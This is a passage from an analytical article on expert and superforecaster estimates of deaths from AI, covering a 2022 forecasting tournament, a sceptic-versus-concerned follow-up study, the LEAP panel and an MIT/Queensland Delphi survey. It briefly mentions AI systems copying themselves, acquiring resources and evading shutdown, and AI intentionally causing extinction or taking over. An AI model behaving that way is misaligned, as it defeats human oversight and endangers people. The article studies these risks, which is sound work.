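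Separating extinction from other catastrophes gives a better lower bound. If 0.38 of the 2.13 percentage points are for extinction, the other 1.75 points are for catastrophes with more survivors. If those catastrophes killed 10% of people, they would add 18 million expected deaths, for a total of 57 million. If they killed nearly everyone, the total would be about 220 million. The same method works for the experts' estimates.

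| Expected deaths from AI by 2100 | Extinction only | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 39 million | 57 million | 220 million |
| AI experts | 310 million | 400 million | 1.2 billion |

The ranges do not overlap, so the gap between the groups matters more than the missing information about death tolls. With the catastrophe question alone, the highest possible total within each group's range would be ten times the lowest, because the threshold is 10%. Adding the extinction question reduces this to a factor of about four for the superforecasters and three for the experts.

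These totals also depend on using the population of 2100, which includes people not yet born. With today's 8.2 billion people, expected deaths from extinction would be 31 million for the superforecasters and 246 million for the experts. Using medians is a more serious problem, because a median doesn't reflect how high the most worried forecasters' estimates were. Calculating expected deaths from each person's forecast and then taking the mean would probably give higher totals, especially for the superforecasters, most of whom gave answers close to zero.

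### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, or that the experts were the wrong people to present it. One participant had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up study that tested these explanations in April and May 2023.

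The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. In the tournament, the sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the initial gap is not evidence about opinion in general, and the study could only test whether the gap would close.

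The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
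| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

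Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the result, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well in a final survey. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed an exception. The concerned group's own list of arguments began with the claim that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned group's case, and their own list began with the claim that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Soares had made the same complaint about Carlsmith's six premises.

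Another reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain the steps, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. A third thought this was probably right, but still saw the sceptics' refusal to change their estimates as strong evidence against the concerned group. This reader said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that superforecasters had little to lose by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%.

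### What counted as an existential catastrophe

The study defined existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

This is a poor proxy for a death toll, because it would not count a case in which AI systems took over, killed 7 billion people and ran a booming economy with the rest alive. The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

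The sceptics' answer is about eight times their final figure for existential catastrophe, so they evidently thought AI was much more likely to kill billions than to end humanity. With today's population, a 1% chance that more than 60% of people die means at least 49 million expected deaths. Multiplying their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by the whole population gives only 10 million. The choice of question makes little difference for the concerned group, whose 32% answer gives at least 1.6 billion expected deaths and whose 20% for existential catastrophe gives 1.6 billion.

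The two groups were closer on this question in relative terms, with the concerned group's probability 32 times the sceptics', compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe. But the difference between their probabilities grew from about 20 percentage points to 31, and expected deaths depend on that difference. Disagreement about whether a few people would survive therefore explains only a small part of the dispute over how many would die.

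### The search for a question that would change minds

The organisers also looked for cruxes, which they defined as questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the participants proposed about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four questions for forecasts of about an hour each.

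For each question, participants gave the probability of the near-term event, C, and their probability of existential catastrophe, U, if it happened. The organisers then worked out what each person should believe if it did not happen, using

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + (1 - P(C))\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of an almost perfect crux. Alice thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and Bob thinks it is 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and one of them will move almost all the way to the other's view.

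The best real question fell far short of this. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The organisers calculated its effect for each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The pair with the median effect had the aliases Blake and Yael.

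| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 22%. The average of the two possible gaps, weighted by that probability, is 21.7 points, one point less than the original gap. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%, or 1.2 points.

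The expected reduction is small partly because the gap would widen if testers found the abilities. Yael would become more worried, while Blake's view would hardly change. The pair would get closer only if testers did not find the abilities, mostly because Yael would become a little less worried. Unlike Alice and Bob, Blake and Yael disagree about what such a finding would mean as well as how likely it is.

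The rules of probability also limit how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate to 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of this.

The one-point figure applies to the median pair and to a single question. For another pair, Flint and Riley, the same question would be expected to remove 23% of their disagreement. The organisers did not ask what people would believe after several surprising events, which together could change beliefs more than any one event. With only 22 participants, they could not reliably rank most of the questions.

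For each group, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved theirs. The median sceptic would not change theirs in response. Sceptics would raise their estimates to 1% if the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction. If people rely this heavily on their peers, then 11 similar forecasts from one group provide less evidence than 11 independent ones, as with the language models.

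### Harm before and after 2100

The two groups' views of AI itself were much closer than their estimates of the risk. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

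The sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and feared that people would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than they were.

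At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Chance that AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
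| Total over the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for each period add up to more than their total because every figure is a separate median. Even so, the table shows that most of the harm the concerned group expected would come by 2100, but only a small part of what the sceptics expected would. The sceptics could therefore give low estimates of deaths this century and still worry a lot about AI. One sceptic described a 1% risk as high.

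The groups still disagreed widely about the chance of extinction before 2100, mainly because of what AI systems might do on their own. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction at 12%, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through people's deliberate misuse of AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%.

### How well the forecasters predicted AI progress

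By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
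|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The actual gold-medal result came in 2025, and *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems solved every problem at the Olympiad a year later. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that an earlier group of forecasters had also underestimated the first year's progress on MATH and MMLU.

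All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single result, they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by roughly 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1, which is the product of the experts' probabilities for the four results divided by the product of the superforecasters'.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that current trends would continue. The experts' advantage on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram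 in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

Newer forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. One of the largest misses in Todd's October 2026 review comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems. Todd, who took part in the institute's newer panel on AI, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He found that leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, and that the advances they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

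Some forecasts were accurate. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was also about right on a test of AI research tasks but 20 points too low on a computer security test.

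Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the most worried reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was. They helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. The scenario was still much closer to what happened than most forecasts, and on one measure, revenue, it was too cautious. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

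### What these errors mean for forecasts of deaths

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their forecasts of long-run risk. People who underestimated AI progress didn't give consistently lower risks, so readers can't adjust for such a bias or use the track record to decide whose death estimate to believe.

It does cast doubt on one input to those estimates, the date when very capable AI will arrive. A survey after the tournament gives an idea of how much that date matters. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. The table uses survey respondents' answers and a population of 10.3 billion.

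| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, original forecast | 0.225% | 2% |
| Expected deaths | 23 million | 210 million |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Expected deaths | 100 million | 620 million |

If both groups were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' expected deaths would thus rise about fourfold, to half the experts' figure without that assumption. The experts' figure would also rise, and the difference between the groups would grow from about 190 million deaths to 520 million. Faster progress should make both groups more worried, but it would not by itself bring their estimates closer.

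The fourfold increase is only a rough guide. The survey question did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction, and superforecasters in the tournament had put extinction from all causes at 1%, so part of the increase may come from other dangers. Participants also gave a single answer for AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2070, although the earlier date would leave 40 more years for a disaster. No one has shown that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to conditional questions like this one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

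The errors about progress may also reveal a problem with the sceptics' reasoning. They expected AI to change the world slowly, but its abilities have improved much faster than most superforecasters expected. If the sceptics relied on the same assumption when they judged that people would have time to respond to dangerous AI, they should be less confident of that too. In the sceptics' favour, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far. AI's abilities have advanced faster than their consequences, roughly as the sceptics predicted when they said that powerful AI would take a long time to displace people. Mass death would be such a consequence, but an AI might be able to cause it long before businesses had finished reorganising around the technology.

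Waiting until 2030 will not settle which group gave the better death estimates. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that AI would cause no global catastrophe by then, and the experts gave 99.65%, so if none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1. Another forecast should reveal more about the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped run the 2008 Oxford survey, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists.

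## Two 2026 panels with different death thresholds

The tournament's main AI questions were about the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Two sets of expert estimates published in 2026 also cover smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists about harm on the scale of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

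The institute's panel gave roughly a 15% chance of one of its smaller events by 2031, but the specialists gave each of 18 separate risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because both thresholds use "or" to join alternative criteria. For the same reason, neither result gives a probability of mass death.

### Catastrophe forecasts from a standing panel

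The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in waves since the summer of 2025. One early report, *Wave 2* (2025), covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry.

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is at most a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute also published forecasts that assume neither scenario. As in the tournament, a global catastrophe is one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

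| AI-related catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With today's population, a 5% chance by 2100 means between 41 million and 410 million expected deaths, depending on how many people such a catastrophe would kill. The range is 16 million to 164 million if progress is slow and 82 million to 820 million if it is rapid.

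The 5% is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The two groups contain different people, and about a fifth of LEAP's experts are economists, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The medians also don't show how widely experts disagreed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

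### What the slow and rapid scenarios show

The scenario forecasts are conditional probabilities, so readers who disagree with the panel about the speed of AI progress can still use its judgement about the danger. Someone who is sure that progress will be rapid can use the 10% figure instead of the 5%.

There is some reason to lean that way. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems three months after wave 9 closed. But the rapid scenario also requires AI to match people at physical work, and a mathematical proof is not evidence that it can.

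The panel's estimates don't reliably show how likely it thinks each scenario is, because its scale also has a moderate scenario and each figure is a separate median. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and the medians could be combined like one person's estimates, the 2050 figures would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The 2100 figures would imply 37.5%.

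The LEAP survey asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, which would have supplied the missing weights. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out the difference and reports that the LEAP team then corrected its wording. In wave 8, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly when the rapid scenario would arrive. The answers to that question are a better basis for weighting the forecasts.

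The institute emphasises that the risk is about five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the ratio is 12.5. These ratios don't measure how much danger faster progress causes, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an arms race between governments. AI progress is rapid in 80% of the worlds with a race and in 20% of the worlds without one. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% with a race and 1% without, whatever the speed of AI. Then

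$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{rapid}) = 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 1\% = 4.2\%$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{slow}) = 0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 1.8\%$$

A forecaster who understood this hypothetical world perfectly would report more than twice the risk in the rapid scenario, even though slowing AI down without ending the race would not prevent any deaths.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed itself matters, because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

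The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. In the slow scenario, the risk from AI was 2% and AI's share was about 30%, which suggests a total of roughly 7%. Subtracting AI's share leaves about 5% for all other causes in both scenarios, so nearly all the extra risk in the rapid scenario seems to come from AI. The split depends on what people count as AI-related. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

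The speed of progress is an awkward condition for a government to use in forecasts, because it can't simply choose a speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends asking how forecasts change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. It also advises using forecasts to prepare for a range of futures instead of planning around a single number. The MIT and Queensland study comes closer to following the first recommendation, since its two scenarios differ in what governments and companies do.

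### A hundred points over five levels of harm

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

The study divided AI risk into 24 categories, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm according to how likely each was over the next five years, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of that level.

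The team defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how the scale works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
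| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by the most severe one, according to the definitions that MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, published with its data. A loss of $100 billion or a worldwide loss of privacy therefore counted as catastrophic even if nobody died.

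Experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
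|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, but only five were above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The count of 18 is uncertain because the interval for false information extends below 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

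The comparison between scenarios is also rough. The team kept the description of mitigations short, so one expert may have pictured strict licensing and another a few voluntary standards. The highest probabilities fell furthest, but Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether experts considered those risks easier to reduce or whether the higher numbers had more room to fall.

### A 15% chance beside eighteen risks above 10%

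In its question about smaller disasters, LEAP asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They pointed less often to transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

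Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying that by the experts' 62% chance that it happens gives a 15.5% chance of such an event by 2031. The same calculation gives 17.5% for the superforecasters. Both results are approximate because they are products of medians.

Any single AI disaster that killed a million people would also meet LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, and both studies use the same financial threshold. The Delphi experts' probability of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses should therefore be no higher than LEAP's 15%, but they gave each of two risks more than 20%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

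Saeri and colleagues warn against that last calculation. They did not ask for the joint probability, and the risks overlap. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases a model with dangerous capabilities, and a terrorist uses it to make a biological weapon. That one disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If all the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would equal the largest single figure, 21.5%. Overlap can therefore explain how so many risks exceed 10%, but it can't bring the total down to 15%.

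The remaining gap is small, and could exist only because LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer on extinction or disempowerment was three times the median. The Delphi answers look similarly skewed. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated that risk, the width of the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. A spread that wide suggests many low answers and a minority of very high ones. If the ratio of mean to median were the same as in 2023, the median would be about 7%. The Delphi team has published its data, so anyone can calculate the actual median.

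Part of the gap comes from the Delphi study's assumption of business as usual. LEAP's question about harmful events did not include this assumption, and its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If the Delphi study's two scenarios were equally likely, its figure for dangerous capabilities would be about 17%, close to LEAP's 15%.

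The choice of experts probably matters too, though its effect is harder to measure. The Delphi team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 participants volunteered or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, particularly about the subjects they chose to work on. They add that their panel consists of risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, and that 79% of it came from Europe or North America.

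When all 272 experts picked their top three worries from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralisation second. The specialists' attachment to their own subjects therefore doesn't seem to explain why those two risks ranked near the top, though it may still have raised the estimated probabilities.

Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI catastrophe a much lower probability than the AI experts did, but LEAP's superforecasters gave its smaller events a higher probability than the experts did. This complicates the idea that the specialists are simply too gloomy. Forecasters with good records evidently find an AI disaster of some kind quite likely, and mainly doubt that it would kill a large part of humanity.

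### What the "or" lets in

Overlap, means and scenarios could together reconcile the numbers even if both studies had asked about the same events, but the Delphi threshold also includes harms that LEAP's excludes. A worldwide slide into authoritarian rule would be catastrophic on the Delphi scale even if it caused no deaths or economic damage, and this seems a natural way for the centralisation of power to reach the top level. It would meet LEAP's threshold only if some event along the way killed 50 people or cost $100 billion.

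The studies may also differ in whether they count harm from one event or add it up across many. LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years, which an expert could take to mean the total from thousands of incidents. The people who tested the survey seem to have read it that way. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage every year.

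A Delphi expert could reach the catastrophic level for fraud and scams by adding up ordinary crimes, none of which LEAP would count as a major event. Americans reported almost $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. In the slow scenario, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Filling in the years between gives total losses of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030, compared with about $240 billion in the rapid scenario. AI would be responsible for only part of these losses, but the FBI's total also leaves out unreported losses and most of the world.

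In a written comment on discrimination, one of the specialists doubted that pragmatic measures could keep deaths from biased AI below 100 over five years, or its cost below $20 billion a year. At $20 billion a year, the five-year cost would be $100 billion, enough to classify the harm as catastrophic. Reaching the same level by deaths would take a million, 10,000 times as many as 100.

The death and financial parts of each threshold are far from equal. American agencies will spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death, a figure known as the value of a statistical life. At that rate, the Delphi study's million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times its financial threshold. LEAP's fifty deaths are equivalent to $500 million, one two-hundredth of its financial threshold. An AI disaster can therefore qualify far more easily through financial losses in the Delphi study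 and through deaths in LEAP. This makes LEAP's 62% mostly a forecast about deaths, though perhaps only dozens of them, while the Delphi study's 21.5% may mostly be a forecast about financial losses.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They kept a single scale because separate ones would have made a survey of 24 risks too long. A single scale is reasonable for ranking risks, which was the study's purpose, but it makes the probabilities unsuitable for estimating deaths.

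They also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a Metaculus question about AI causing a thousand deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a weak check because a probability of 20% is within an order of magnitude of anything from 2% to 100%. The Metaculus question also has its own compound threshold, with different numbers for both deaths and losses.

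### How the threshold changed in the press

The researchers' own publicity included outcomes other than deaths. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the study's lead researchers, speaks of at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Deaths come first in that list and in the study's abstract, and news reports tended to mention deaths first and leave the other outcomes until later or omit them.

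Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions". It gave the full threshold several paragraphs later. A reader who stopped at the first sentence would have taken the estimate, 21%, as the probability of mass death, but a very expensive cyberattack could also meet the threshold.

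*These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, a summary by the German AI news site AInauten, went further and changed harm that "could kill millions" to harm "killing millions". *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, in the Australian trade publication IDM, gave no death toll in its headline and did not explain what "catastrophic" meant.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) gave the full definition directly below its headline. The headline made a different mistake by stating that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The study's 21.5% was an average probability, not a share of scientists. The average would be the same if every expert had answered 21.5%, and all of them would then think a catastrophe possible but unlikely. The estimate was also for catastrophic harm from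 dangerous capabilities, and many experts may have considered the capabilities themselves much more likely.

The summary page for MIT's study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This comparison also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. The frameworks would surely treat a 10% chance of a million deaths as intolerable, but it is much less obvious that they would treat a 10% chance of $100 billion in losses, spread over five years and the whole world, the same way.

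### Getting a probability of deaths alone

No calculation can separate deaths from other kinds of harm in the published Delphi results. Suppose an expert puts 21 points on "catastrophic" for weapons and cyberattacks: 14 for huge financial losses with few deaths, 4 for intangible harm and 3 for an attack that kills more than a million people. A colleague also gives 21 points, all for engineered pandemics that kill more than a million. Their published answers would be identical, but her probability of more than a million deaths is 3% and his is 21%. That implies at least 30,000 expected deaths for her and 210,000 for him.

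The simplest remedy would be to ask the experts how many of their catastrophic points involve more than a million deaths. This would need no new definitions, because the scale already defines physical harm separately. Researchers would also have to say whether a million deaths across many separate incidents should count, and either ask about AI as a whole or find out how much the 24 risks overlap.

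Even then, the answers would give only a minimum for expected deaths, as with any threshold question. The level below, "severe" harm, covers any toll from 100 deaths to a million, so a 30% chance of it could mean anywhere from 30 to 300,000 expected deaths. Splitting that level at 10,000 deaths, and the top one at 100 million, would greatly reduce the uncertainty.

LEAP's answers imply that the chance of a million deaths from AI by about 2030 should be between 0.3% and about 15%. The lower limit is the panel's estimate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which would also kill more than a million people. The upper limit comes from the question about 50 deaths, which a single disaster with a million deaths would also satisfy. The 10% that the Samotsvety forecasters gave in 2024 for a somewhat longer period falls within this range, but so would an estimate 20 times lower. LEAP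 has no question with a threshold between 50 and 820 million deaths, and adding one about a million would narrow the range more than any reanalysis of the existing answers.

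## Expert estimates inside models of specific attacks

LEAP's forecasters and the Delphi specialists had to judge in one step how likely AI was to cause a large disaster. A modeller can instead take one kind of attack, divide the path from an AI system's abilities to the harm into parts, and ask experts only about the parts that no one can measure. Carlsmith divided his takeover argument in a similar way, but he had to supply all six probabilities from his own judgement. For an established crime such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, police and security companies have some records of how often attacks happen and what they cost. Experts can start from those records and estimate how much AI would change the frequency and cost of attacks.

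Engineers developed this approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The analysts in that study used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from one failure to its possible consequences. They gave each failure a probability and combined these into a probability for the accident.

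The method works best when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail, as they can for pumps and valves. A general-purpose AI system can go wrong, or help someone do harm, in ways that nobody has listed. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors proposed an adaptation for AI. Assessors consider a system's abilities, its knowledge, the things it can act on and the parts of society it could affect, and trace how each might lead to harm. They then place the likelihood and severity of the harm in wide bands. Expected deaths are calculated by multiplying the two, so if each band spans a factor of ten, the result spans a factor of a hundred.

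### SaferAI's six steps

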